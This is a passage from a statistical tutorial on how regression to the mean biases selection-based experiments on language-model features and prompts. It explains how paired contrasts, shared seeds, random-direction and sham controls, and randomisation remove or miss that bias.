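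Here M is the total change the researcher expects, R is the part that regression would produce anyway, and V is the variance of the change among selected participants. This variance is smaller than in the whole population because people selected by a cutoff have similar baselines.

Linden gives an example with a population average of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.6 between measurements. With a cutoff of 60 and an anticipated change of 15, regression accounts for 6.1 points, and the study needs seven participants. A calculation that ignores regression gives three. With a cutoff of 65 and an anticipated change of 8, regression accounts for 7.76 points. The study then needs 8,661 participants to detect the remaining 0.24 points, while the usual calculation gives nine.

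Applied to the ablation example, the formula gives about 55 features for an effect of −0.18. Ignoring regression would give two.

In simulations without a treatment effect, Linden's method gave false positives 4.9% to 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But the simulated data followed the bell curves that the method assumes, and the method used the exact averages and correlations, which real studies have to estimate. In the extreme example, raising the assumed correlation from 0.60 to 0.62 reduces the required number of participants from 8,661 to about 1,250. At 0.58, regression alone would produce more than the whole anticipated change. Adding participants can't fix a study this close to the boundary, because a larger sample doesn't remove an error in the assumed correlation.

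### Unequal noise and long tails

The corrections so far use one value of ρ for every unit, but some features are much noisier than others. A feature that reads 50 on one text in a hundred and zero on the rest has a true level of 0.5. In a sample of 100 texts, its average will be 1.5 or more about 8% of the time, while a feature that reads 0.5 on every text will always average 0.5. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) provides some evidence that rare features are less dependable. It studied a type of sparse autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, and found that features often dropped out when the text was paraphrased. These failures were concentrated in rare features.

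Noisier units are more likely to pass an extreme cutoff. Suppose half of the 10,000 features have a noise variance of 0.04 and the other half 0.28, which leaves the average at 0.16 and the overall reliability at 0.36. About 99 of the top 100 would come from the noisy half. They would average 2.47 at selection and fall by 1.11, but shrinkage with the overall reliability predicts a fall of only 0.94. The researcher could estimate a separate reliability for each feature, but those estimates would also be noisy.

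Long tails can cause the opposite error. Suppose true levels start at 0.7 and thin out exponentially, with the same average of 1.0 and standard deviation of 0.3 as before. The noise is unchanged, so ρ is still 0.36. The top 1% would average 2.65 at selection and 2.12 on fresh texts, a fall of 0.53. Shrinkage predicts a fall of 1.06, twice as much, because it underestimates how many features are truly that active. A researcher who relied on it could subtract enough to hide a real reduction or even make it look like an increase.

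The shrinkage formula works less well when prompts fall into groups with very different failure rates. If 95% of prompts each fail a tenth of the time and the other 5% always fail, nearly every prompt with eight or more failures out of ten belongs to the second group. These prompts will keep failing every time, but the formula predicts that their failure rate will fall to 84%.

Linden's 2013 study also tested the cutoff formula on real, skewed data from 118 people who completed a health survey twice without treatment. The 34 with the lowest scores gained 8.28 points, but the formula predicted only 3.38. Linden attributes the difference to skewness, but part of it may come from a rise in the overall average, which a formula for regression alone would miss. The other 84 people's average barely changed, so the average for all 118 must have risen by about 2.4 points.

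### Measurements on real features

A direct test would measure the average activation of the selected features at selection and again on fresh texts. No known published study has done this for language-model features. The fall of 0.85 therefore comes from a derivation, and real features may fall by more or less.

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) changed the context, format or wording of prompts and selected the features whose activations changed most, if the changes were usually in the same direction. They then tested the selected features on new variants of the same prompts. Across 27 autoencoders, 95% of the new responses were in the expected direction, compared with 76% for random features from the same pool of candidates.

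In a second experiment, Mei and Ma compared this method with selecting features only by the size of their change. Features selected by size alone repeated their direction less often, at 82% against 88% in Gemma 3 4B and 79% against 87% in Llama 3.1 8B. We would expect this if selecting by size picks up more luck. These percentages don't measure how much the changes shrank, though, because a change can keep its direction while losing most of its size.

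*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used 38 prompts to find 26 features associated with a model correcting itself after steering pushed it off topic, and measured the effect of ablating them on the same prompts. To check whether this reuse had biased the result, the paper repeated the ablation on 20 new prompts. The model corrected itself on 5.0% of these trials before ablation, compared with 3.8% on the original set, and ablation still reduced the rate by 30% to 45%. This is reassuring about the ablation, but it doesn't show whether the features themselves were less active on the new prompts, because the rates measure only behaviour.

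Researchers who already have the activations could measure the fall without running the model again. They would rank the features on half of the texts, keep the top 1%, and compare the average activation of those features on the two halves.

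## How a paired contrast removes the selection bias

To subtract the expected fall, a researcher has to estimate ρ, choose the right population average and know roughly how the true levels are distributed. None of this is necessary if the researcher measures each selected unit again without the intervention. The fall in this control measurement is due to regression. If regression lowers the treated measurement by the same amount, the difference between the two measurements is the effect of the intervention.

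### Why the baseline drops out

Write θ for a unit's true level, e for the noise in each measurement and δ for the change that the intervention causes. The selection baseline, the control measurement and the treated measurement are then

B = θ + e_B

C = θ + e_C

T = θ + δ + e_T

For the top 1% of features in the noisier example, e_B averages 0.85. The noise in a treated measurement on fresh texts averages zero, so the expected before-and-after gap for the selected features is

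E[T − B] = δ − 0.85

Suppose the true effect is −0.20. The features average 2.33 at selection and 1.28 with the intervention, a gap of −1.05, and about four fifths of that gap is regression. The control measurement averages 1.48, so it changes by −0.85 from the same baseline. Subtracting one change from the other gives

(T − B) − (C − B) = T − C

or −1.05 + 0.85 = −0.20. The baseline cancels exactly, for every single feature and for any distribution of true levels. What remains is T − C = δ + e_T − e_C, the effect plus the difference between two errors. Once the researcher has chosen the features, B has no further use in estimating the effect.

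Neuroscientists face almost the same problem. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) imagine researchers who find no overall change in firing rates after a manipulation, then group the neurons by baseline activity and find that the groups responded differently. Regression to the mean alone would move the firing rates of both the low-activity and high-activity groups toward the average. A second recording without the manipulation would show the same pattern.

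### Heavy drinkers who improved without treatment

The change from B to C appears in untreated people. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, followed 967 students in New Zealand who filled in a questionnaire about their drinking twice, six months apart. A score of 8 or more indicates hazardous drinking.

| First score | Average at first | Six months later | Change |
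|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 8.87 | 9.85 | +0.98 |
| 8 or more | 14.0 | 14.4 | +0.43 |
| 12 or more | 16.8 | 16.6 | −0.22 |
| 16 or more | 20.2 | 19.0 | −1.15 |
| 20 or more | 23.4 | 21.4 | −1.99 |

The students as a whole drank more over the year, but the scores of those who had started at 20 or more fell by about two points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 3.2). If their scores would otherwise have risen by 0.98 like everyone else's, regression lowered their average by about three points. McCambridge and colleagues warn that this assumes heavy and light drinkers were under the same influences. If pressure from other students affected light drinkers more, that would explain some of the pattern.

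With a control group, there is no need to separate the general rise from the regression, because both occur in C as well as T. Among students who scored 8 or more, the rise outweighed the regression, so a programme that lowered scores by 0.43 would have seemed to have no effect unless the students were compared with a control group. *The need to control for regression to the mean* explains that medical trials compare patients on a drug with a placebo group, rather than with their own first readings, because patients on a placebo also regress.

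### Two interventions and one baseline

Researchers often try several interventions on the same units and report each as a change from the shared baseline. For two interventions, the difference between the changes is

(T₁ − B) − (T₂ − B) = T₁ − T₂

so the baseline cancels again, and the expected result is δ₁ − δ₂. This shows which intervention lowers the measurement more, but not whether either of them works. If the true effects on the selected features were −0.20 and −0.05, the reported changes would be −1.05 and −0.90. Their difference of −0.15 is correct. But the two interventions look almost equally strong, when one has four times the effect of the other. Two useless interventions would each show a change of −0.85.

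According to *Interpretation of within-group change in randomised trials* (Kypri, 2020), a Swedish trial of telephone counselling for problem drinkers led to this mistake. After six months, 61% of the people who received the usual counselling were drinking at low-risk levels, compared with 68% of those who received a less labour-intensive version. The difference could have been due to chance. The trial's investigators concluded that the new version had produced favourable changes similar to those of the usual one.

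Kypri replies that regression is a simpler explanation for the improvement in both groups, since people tend to call a helpline when their drinking is at its worst. He argues that a trial without an uncounselled group can't show whether the counselling worked.

### The condition for cancellation

The contrast recovers δ only if the two remaining errors cancel on average:

E[e_T | selected] = E[e_C | selected]

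A paired contrast removes the selection bias if selection shifts the average error in both measurements by the same amount. Neither average has to be zero, and the errors don't have to be independent of each other.

Medical studies can fail this condition even when each patient serves as their own control. In a crossover trial, patients receive the treatment and the control in separate periods. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, expect regression to be similar in both periods, unless patients join during a flare-up of pain. The first period may then show a larger improvement than the second, and if the treatment came first, the end of the flare-up would look like an effect of the treatment.

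A language model doesn't have this problem, because a researcher can run it from the same starting state with and without the intervention, in either order. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes a similar point about repeated answers, noting that a model can answer the same question again without remembering its first answer, which people can't do. For a model, whether the condition holds depends on which prompts and random choices C and T share with B.

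### Fresh prompts, old prompts and reused baselines

The safest design measures both C and T on fresh prompts or, when the units are prompts, on fresh responses. Both errors then average zero, and the selected features have expected readings of 1.48 and 1.28. The expected difference is the same whether C and T share one set of fresh texts or use two sets from the same source, though sharing one set usually gives a more precise estimate.

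Measuring both on the selection prompts also works if the effect is additive, meaning that the intervention adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the reading. Suppose the model writes a response to each prompt, the researcher reads the features during those responses, and three quarters of the noise variance comes from the choice of prompts. New responses to the old prompts remove the luck of sampling but not the luck of the prompts. C averages 2.12 and T averages 1.92, both 0.64 higher than on fresh prompts, yet the difference is still −0.20. (An effect proportional to the level would be too large by the same proportion as the level.)

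The control C has to be a fresh measurement. Reusing the untreated baseline B would save computation, but T − C would then be the before-and-after difference, which still includes the selection bias. For example, the prompts that failed at least eight times out of ten averaged 84% failures at selection and 63% in fresh samples. A fix that truly lowers the failure rate by 10 points would bring it to 53%. The measured improvement would be 10 points against a fresh control, but 31 points against the reused baseline.

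Pooling the ten old responses with ten new ones would only halve the bias, giving an apparent improvement of about 21 points. In the example where the model writes new responses to old prompts, reusing B would give an effect of −0.41 instead of −0.20. The bias is smaller there because the prompts are the same and only the random sampling of responses differs.

Reusing B is harmless when nothing in the measurement is random. Activations on the same texts don't change between untreated runs, so B is already the control measurement. The features average 2.33 without the intervention and 2.13 with it, so its effect on those particular texts is −0.20, with no noise.

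Greedy decoding extends this to behaviour, as long as the hardware and software give repeatable results. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used it to test whether steering Gemma 3 27B towards higher or lower confidence changes how often it declines to answer. They built the steering direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers, chosen from the 75 most extreme at each end. They then compared runs with and without steering on 500 different questions. Luck in the extreme answers may have affected the steering direction, but it couldn't create a difference between the two runs.

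### Selecting on the treated and control measurements themselves

A researcher can even use the same data to select units and to measure the effect. Brain researchers sometimes average a signal over two experimental conditions, find the moment when that average is strongest, and test whether the conditions differ at that moment. Similarly, a researcher could rank features by the average of T and C, then test T − C on the top ones. Luck in either measurement can get a feature selected, but if both are equally noisy and the intervention does nothing, luck raises T and C by the same amount on average and cancels in T − C.

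Unequal noise upsets this balance. If the selection score is w_T·T + w_C·C, where the two weights add to one, the covariance between its noise and the noise in T − C is

w_T·Var(e_T) − w_C·Var(e_C)

when the errors are independent. Suppose the researcher measures C on four times as many texts as T, so the noise variances are 0.04 and 0.16, and then ranks the features by the plain average of the two readings. The covariance is 0.06. With the same true levels as before, the top 1% would appear to gain 0.43 from an intervention that does nothing, because more of the luck behind their selection was in T.

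*Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) solves this by weighting each condition by its number of trials. In the feature example, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, which makes the covariance zero. Earlier researchers had held that selecting and testing on the same data required equal numbers of trials. Bowman and colleagues prove that the numbers can differ if every trial counts equally in the selection average, and their simulations suggest that the method also works when successive trials are correlated.

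### How precise the contrast is

A contrast with no bias can still be noisy. Suppose the errors in T and C each have variance σ² and have a correlation of r with each other. The variance of T − C across units is

Var(T − C) = 2σ²(1 − r) + σ_δ²

where σ_δ² is the variance of the effects, or how much the intervention's effect differs from one unit to another. The true levels don't appear in the formula because subtracting C removes them. If the units are independent, the standard error of the average effect is the square root of this variance divided by the number of units. For the 100 selected features, with σ² = 0.16, the standard errors are:

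| Correlation r | Every feature has the same effect | Effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.032 |

If the effect is the same for every feature, an effect of −0.20 is 3.5 standard errors from zero at r = 0 and nearly eight at r = 0.8. A high correlation helps less when effects differ between features, because the chance variation that T and C share doesn't reduce those differences.

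If an intervention can act on one feature at a time, the researcher could instead apply it to a random half of the 100 features and leave the other half alone. That would also remove the bias, since regression should affect randomly assigned groups equally, as Linden points out. But the two halves contain different features, whose true levels differ, and this raises the standard error to 0.094. Doubling the number of texts, to use as many measurements as the paired design, would only lower it to 0.075.

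The control measurement adds noise of its own, so pairing doesn't always need fewer features than subtracting a known regression. Detecting an effect of −0.18 takes about 55 features when the researcher knows the regression exactly and needs no control. A paired contrast takes 78 at r = 0 but only 16 at r = 0.8, and the two methods need the same number at an r of about 0.3.

Miller gives an equivalent formula for two models that answer the same questions. In his worked example, the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. He calculates that pairing reduces the variance by a third, but his formula gives a reduction of a half.

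Pairing reduces variance much more in some cases than in others. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tested models on original and altered images and divided the variance of the paired difference by the variance it would have without pairing. The ratio was about one third for digital corruptions, 0.55 and 0.87 on two other sources of images, and close to one for the most extreme alterations, where scores on the altered images hardly varied and so had little covariance with scores on the originals.

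Sampling more responses per prompt can help as much as pairing. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the noise from sampling answers usually exceeded the variation across questions in the gap between the two models. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy typically must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

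The σ_δ² term accounts for the variance of the effects. The researcher needs it to generalise to features selected in the same way from other samples, but not to make a claim about the average effect on these 100 features.

### Sharing prompts and random numbers

The correlation r comes from luck shared by T and C. If both use the same fresh texts, a text that happens to suit a feature raises both readings, so the difference contains less noise. When responses are sampled, the model makes new random choices each time, so the researcher can start both runs from the same seed, a number that determines all the random numbers in a run.

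In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave two models the same random numbers for choosing tokens, so that the models would choose the same token whenever their probabilities agreed. They showed that this leaves the expected difference in scores unchanged and lowers the variance of the difference if the scores are positively correlated.

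With shared random numbers, comparing two Llama models of different sizes on multiple-choice computer science questions took 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference with the same accuracy. The saving reached 75% for very similar models but almost vanished for very different ones. A steered model has the same weights as the original, so sharing random numbers will probably help when the intervention is gentle. But once the two responses diverge, the same random numbers apply to different sentences, and the correlation may weaken.

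Shared seeds don't always reduce variance. If the same random numbers tend to help one run and hurt the other, r is negative and pairing adds variance. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which tested the method in an economic simulation, likewise limits the benefit to positively correlated outcomes. *Cord* (2026) proves that shared seeds can never increase the variance, but the proof applies to two settings drawn at random from the same distribution, and a treated run and a control run are not interchangeable in this way.

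The seeds should also be new. Rerunning the untreated model with the seeds from selection reproduces the selection responses, so C equals B and includes all of the luck that got the prompts selected. The treated run keeps only part of that luck, roughly a fraction r. Reusing the old seeds in both runs therefore cancels the bias only if r is 1. For the failing prompts, where the full bias was 21 points, an r of 0.5 would leave a bias of about 11 points.

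Sharing random numbers can also change how many prompts seem to improve. Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers, and an intervention raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 50%. With independent samples, the treated run does better in 30% of pairs and worse in 20%. With the method of Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the treated run does better in 10% of pairs and never does worse. The average improvement is 10 points either way, so the researcher should report the average instead of the share of prompts that improved.

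### Why 100 features are not 100 observations

The standard errors in the table treat the features as independent, but features measured on the same texts share some of their sampling error. For example, if an intervention has a larger effect on code than on prose, and the sample happens to contain a lot of code, many of the 100 differences will be too large together. Using different texts for T and C would make this worse, because a text that strongly activates every feature would then affect only one of the two measurements.

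If the differences for any two features have a correlation of κ, the variance of the average over n features is larger than the independent formula gives by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)κ

With 100 features and a κ of 0.05, the factor is about 6. The standard error at r = 0.8 rises from 0.025 to 0.062, so the 100 features provide as much information as 17 independent ones. Selecting more features would hardly help, since the standard error can't fall below 0.057. Adding texts would help, because it reduces the shared luck.

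Makin and Orban de Xivry list this common mistake as "inflating the units of analysis." In their example, a researcher measures ten people twice and treats the results as 20 independent observations. This lowers the correlation needed for statistical significance from 0.63 to 0.44, although the study still has only ten people.

Seeds can create the same dependence between prompts. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had models answer sets of test questions many times. When each answer had its own seed, he found no sign in any of 12 experiments that questions tended to be right or wrong together. They did when all the questions in a pass shared one seed, because a random number that favoured the letter B at one step favoured it for every question answered at that step. Sharing the same worked examples across a pass had a similar effect. His test could miss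 small groups of related questions, but the results still suggest that each prompt should have its own seed, shared by its treated and control runs.

For features, the researcher can average T − C over all 100 features on each text and calculate the standard error from how much these averages vary between texts, which treats the texts as the independent observations. Miller recommends a similar correction for test questions that come in groups. The correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages.

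An alternative is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between groups and within them at the same time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this model can reproduce Miller's correction when questions are equally correlated within every group. When the correlation is stronger in some groups than in others, the two methods can give different results, and Miller's is safer because it estimates the variance directly from the data.

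## Choosing the control condition

Comparing a treated unit with an untreated rerun of the same unit shows the total effect of the intervention. Researchers also use other controls, such as a push along a random direction or a second attempt at a failed question, which measure different things.

Suppose the intervention in the feature example adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, and the researcher also tries a random direction of the same length. The 100 features averaged 2.33 when they were selected. On fresh texts they average 1.48 with no intervention, 1.43 with the random direction and 1.28 with the chosen one.

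| Comparison | Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen direction minus selection baseline | −1.05 | The total effect plus regression to the mean |
| Chosen direction minus untreated rerun | −0.20 | The total effect |
| Random direction minus untreated rerun | −0.05 | The effect of any push of that size |
| Chosen direction minus random direction | −0.15 | The effect specific to the chosen direction |

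Only the first row includes regression to the mean, because the other rows compare fresh measurements of the same features. Using a random direction as the control therefore removes the selection bias as well as a rerun does, but it can hide a real effect. If the random direction had also lowered the average to 1.28, the specific effect would be zero, even though the intervention would still lower activity by 0.20.

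### Rerunning failures and successes

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a rerun as a placebo in a robotics study, *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* They tested a system that takes over from the model controlling a simulated robot arm when the arm seems stuck, then hands control back. In one task, the arm had to hit a block with a hammer, and the original model failed in 46% of episodes. With the correction system running, 63.5% of those failed episodes succeeded.

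When the original model was rerun on the scenes it had failed, it succeeded on 43.2% of them. The model's actions are partly random, so many of the failures were bad luck. The system rescued about 20 percentage points more than a plain rerun did, a third of its raw rescue rate.

Successes also regress toward the mean. Of the episodes that first succeeded, 36.8% failed on a plain rerun and 29.1% failed with the correction system. The plain rerun also succeeded on 43.2% of the episodes that first failed. Its gains and losses each come to 19.9% of all episodes, so the success rate stays at 54%. The correction system raises the rate by 13.5 points (95% interval 9.4 to 17.7). A researcher who measures every episode, not only the failures, can estimate this average gain without a separate placebo.

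On the other three tasks, the system rescued between 21.5% and 40.7% of failures, and plain reruns rescued between 20.8% and 43.3%. The study detected no net gain on any of the three, but without the rerun placebo, the system's rescue rates would have looked like a success.

Sheng and colleagues used further controls to find out which part of the system helped. Pausing the arm, or making a fixed movement that ignored the scene, changed the success rate on the hammer task by less than two points. A simple script that moved the arm back to an earlier position raised it by about 15 points, and they could not detect a difference between this script and the learned system. These controls test whether any interruption would have worked and what the learning adds, but they don't address regression to the mean.

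The study also shows why a control should run alongside the treatment. The original model's success rate varied by 14.5 points across eleven launches of identical code on the same scenes. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 9 points if the episodes were independent, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

### Asking a model to try again

Studies of self-correction face the same problem, because they usually start from questions a model got wrong. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave eight small language models their own wrong reasoning along with the correct answer, and asked them to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer. Each model then retried the question with its hint, and accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points.

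In a control condition, a short instruction to try again replaced the hint, and accuracy still rose by an average of 2.45 points. More than half of the gain with hints may therefore have another cause, though the two averages don't cover exactly the same tests.

The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so their accuracy could rise but not fall. Any lucky correct answers still counted. If the robot study had scored its episodes this way, a plain rerun would have seemed to add 19.9 points.

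The control isn't a pure rerun either, because the instruction tells the model that its first answer was wrong. One of the tests asks whether statements about sports are plausible, so a model that learns its answer was wrong can switch to the other answer. The retry gained an average of 4.8 points on that test, compared with about one point on each of two sets of arithmetic problems. To isolate regression, the researchers would have had to repeat the original prompt unchanged.

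### Reruns as part of training

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits a small library of written instructions to improve an agent, which is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. The system tries each proposed edit on up to 18 tasks that the agent previously failed and up to 18 that it previously passed.

It also reruns the current library on the same tasks. F₀ is the number of old failures that now pass, and R₀ is the number of old passes that now fail. F and R are the same counts with the edit in place. The system accepts an edit only if

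(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

Moll and colleagues rerun the tasks because the library may have changed since the agent last attempted them, but the rerun also deals with regression to the mean. Suppose luck alone would turn 30% of the old failures into passes and 20% of the old passes into failures. A useless edit would then appear to fix 5.4 tasks and break 3.6 on average, for a net gain of 1.8. Subtracting F₀ and R₀ reduces the expected gain to zero.

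A single run of 36 tasks is still noisy. At those rates, and if chance affects each run independently, the score of a useless edit would have a standard deviation of three to four tasks, so the system would accept some useless edits by chance. The paper tests eight simplified versions, but none removes only the rerun, so it's unclear how much the rerun contributes to the system's results.

### Random directions

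Adding any large vector to a model's activations can disturb its output. Comparing the steering vector with a random vector of the same length shows how much of the steering effect comes from this disturbance and how much depends on the direction.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, steered Qwen2-7B along a learned direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The error rate on 617 questions fell by 9.1 points, from about 61% to 52%, as they went from a strong push one way to a strong push the other way. A random direction changed the error rate by only 0.8 points, and a random direction with any overlap with the learned one removed changed it by 0.3 points. These two controls are almost the same test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction hardly overlaps with any particular direction.

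A researcher who uses random directions as a control also needs an untreated run, because random directions can damage the output too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features of a small Qwen model at once, and 7 of 72 responses collapsed into placeholder text. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount caused this in only 6 of 2,400 responses, so the collapse depends on the direction. But the random directions also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. An intervention that did the same would look harmless if it were compared only with random directions.

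*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two controls in one formula. The paper tests whether steering helps a model distinguish situations where a behaviour is acceptable from situations where the same behaviour is not. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. In each situation, the margin is the log likelihood the model gives to "expected" minus the log likelihood it gives to "taboo". The separation, S, is the margin for the chef minus the margin for the engineer.

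Write S(v) for the separation when the researcher steers along direction v, and S(0) for the separation without steering. The formula first subtracts the unsteered separation, and then subtracts the average change under five random directions, r₁ to r₅, of the same length:

G(v) = S(v) − S(0)

ΔG(v) = G(v) − [G(r₁) + G(r₂) + G(r₃) + G(r₄) + G(r₅)] / 5

All of these quantities are averages over many pairs of situations. S(0) appears in every G, so it cancels from ΔG, which is the separation under the chosen direction minus the average separation under the random ones. A negative ΔG could therefore mean that steering along the chosen direction reduced the separation or that the random directions increased it, and only G shows the total effect.

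In the multiple-choice format that Gao and colleagues used to build the direction, ΔG averaged −0.86 across four models. It was −0.18 when they swapped two of the answer letters and +0.10 when the models answered in words. Steering therefore did not consistently improve on random directions. Regression to the mean did not affect these results, because the scores involved no random sampling and the unsteered scores were exact controls.

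Even a direction that has a clearly larger effect than random ones may not do what its name suggests. Gao and colleagues built their directions from questions in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. In this format, steering shifted the models towards the intended answer by 4.63 more than random directions did. But when they swapped the meanings of A and C, steering shifted the models towards the intended meaning by only 0.02 and towards the old letter by 3.19, which shows that much of its effect was on the choice of letter.

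### Sham edits of the same size

A sham edit serves the same purpose as a random direction, but it changes the model's input. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) studied models that process EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They removed the alpha band (8–12 Hz) from the recordings and measured the change in how often each autoencoder feature was active. As a sham, they removed an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz.

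Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing the alpha band changed the features an average of 7.33 times as much as the sham did. But EEG signals are stronger at low frequencies, so removing the alpha band also distorted the recordings three to eight times as much as the sham. The larger change in the features may therefore not be specific to alpha waves. When Cao and colleagues weakened the larger edit in each trial until both edits caused the same distortion, the average ratio fell to 1.42, and the ratio was above one in only 19 of the 27 combinations.

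The result also depends on how the researcher measures the size of an edit. When Cao and colleagues left the edits at full strength and divided each response by the distortion it caused, the ratio was 1.32. When they divided by the power removed from the signal instead, it was 0.28, which would suggest that the features are less sensitive to alpha waves than to the sham band.

The study addresses the size of the edit, not regression to the mean, because the ratio averages over all features rather than a selected group. The size of the problem in language models is still unknown. A researcher who replaces a name in a prompt would face a similar choice between matching the number of changed words and matching the change in the model's activations.

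### Matched features from different populations

All of these controls measure the same units with and without the intervention, but a researcher can also use other, untreated units as a control group. If the control features are picked at random, they won't regress on average, while the 100 most active features will fall by 0.85 through regression. A researcher who compares the changes in the two groups would then attribute that whole fall to the intervention.

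Choosing control features with the same baseline as the treated ones accounts for regression to the mean if both groups come from the same population, because features with equal baselines then have equal expected values on fresh texts. This method fails if the groups come from populations with different averages.

For example, suppose the features in one layer average 1.5 and those in another average 1.0, with a reliability of 0.36 within each layer. The researcher intervenes on features from the first layer that measured 2.0 and uses features from the second layer that also measured 2.0 as controls. On fresh texts, each group moves towards the average of its own layer. Even if the intervention does nothing, the expected averages are

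Treated features: 1.5 + 0.36 × (2.0 − 1.5) = 1.68

Control features: 1.0 + 0.36 × (2.0 − 1.0) = 1.36

The intervention would therefore appear to raise activity by 0.32. In general, the false difference is (1 − ρ) times the difference between the population averages. If the intervention truly lowered activity by 0.20, the treated features would average 1.48, still 0.12 above the controls, so the reduction would look like an increase.

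Subtracting the baselines doesn't help, because both are 2.0. Adding more features only makes the estimate of the false difference more precise. A control feature from the second layer would need a baseline of about 2.89 to have the same expected level as the treated features, and the researcher needs the reliability and both averages to calculate this. The figure of 0.32 comes from the formula, not from measurements of real features.

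In a further analysis, Cao and colleagues selected features that had responded strongly to the removal of the alpha band and paired each with a control feature that was about equally active on the unedited recordings. The activity of the selected features was more strongly related to alpha power across recordings, with an average absolute correlation of 0.143 compared with 0.101 for the controls.

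Two groups matched on measured activity can still differ in true activity. This matters less here than in the layer example, because the outcome was a correlation rather than a level of activity. A more direct concern is that some of the recordings used to select the features were also used to compute the correlations, so luck may have contributed to the difference.

### Comparing the most and least active features

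Researchers sometimes compare how an intervention affects units at opposite ends of the range. Take the most active tenth and the least active tenth of the 10,000 features and measure both groups again on fresh texts, with no intervention:

| Group | At selection | Fresh texts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active tenth | 1.88 | 1.32 | −0.56 |
| Least active tenth | 0.12 | 0.68 | +0.56 |

The gap between the groups shrinks from about 1.75 to 0.63. An intervention with no effect, applied before the second measurement, would seem to have lowered activity in the most active features and raised it in the least active ones. Using the least active features as an untreated control group for the most active ones would be even worse, because it would give a false effect of −1.12.

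Regression to the mean can also make a uniform effect look like opposite effects in different groups. If an intervention lowers every feature by 0.20, the most active tenth will seem to fall by 0.76 and the least active tenth will seem to rise by 0.36. With a control measurement for each feature, the paired contrast is −0.20 in both groups.

The researcher can also compare the standard deviations of the treated and control measurements across all 10,000 features. An intervention that evens out activity should reduce the spread, while regression alone leaves it unchanged. Another check is to select the top and bottom tenths by their treated measurements and look back at their baselines. If regression is the only cause, the gap between the groups will seem to have grown from 0.63 at baseline to 1.75 under treatment.

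### When to assign units at random

Randomly assigning half of the selected features to the intervention avoids the problems of matched and opposite groups. It removes the bias from regression to the mean, but gives a less precise estimate than a paired contrast.

It is most useful when the researcher can't measure the same unit twice. For example, a company testing a change to a live chatbot may be able to answer each user's request only once. A physical robot can attempt a task again, but Sheng and colleagues point out that no seed restores exactly the same starting conditions.

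The two halves will still differ by chance, and adjusting for the baseline reduces the error this causes. If the researcher draws 100 features at random from the whole population and divides them into two groups of 50, the groups' baselines would typically differ by about 0.10. With a reliability of 0.36, only 0.036 of that difference should remain on fresh texts. Ignoring the baselines leaves an expected error of 0.036, while subtracting them removes too much and leaves an expected error of 0.064 in the other direction.

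A better method is analysis of covariance, a linear regression that predicts the final measurement from the baseline and from whether the feature received the intervention. The fitted slope removes about the right share of the difference, and the researcher doesn't need to know the reliability or the population average in advance. Adjustment helps much less among the top 1% of features, because their baselines are similar. With 50 features in each half, it would lower the standard error only from 0.094 to 0.093.

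The comparison also requires that treating one unit doesn't affect the others, which is often untrue of features. The autoencoders that Cao and colleagues used keep a fixed number of features active at a time, so suppressing some may let others take their place. If the researcher treated 50 features at once, the other 50 might become more active and no longer show what would have happened without the intervention. Treating one feature at a time in separate runs avoids this, but the researcher could then just as easily measure each feature without the intervention too and use a paired contrast.

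Prompts rarely affect each other if the model answers each one separately. But if an agent carries notes from one task to the next, an intervention on one task may change how the agent handles a later control task. In that case, the researcher should randomly assign whole sequences of tasks to the intervention or the control condition, give each sequence a separate memory, and count each sequence as one observation.

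## What pairing does not remove

Luck in the selection baseline does not affect a paired contrast, because the baseline cancels out of T − C. The cancellation does not help if the researcher uses T − C to decide which features to report. Suppose an intervention has no effect on any of 10,000 features, and the researcher measures T and C on separate sets of fresh texts. If each measurement has a noise standard deviation of 0.4, the contrast has one of 0.57 (√0.32). The 100 features with the largest apparent reductions would then average about −1.5 on these texts and about zero on new ones.

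Pairing does not remove the winner's curse, which is the overestimation of an effect selected because its estimate is large. The name comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. The winner's curse is also regression to the mean, but in the selected contrast instead of the baseline.

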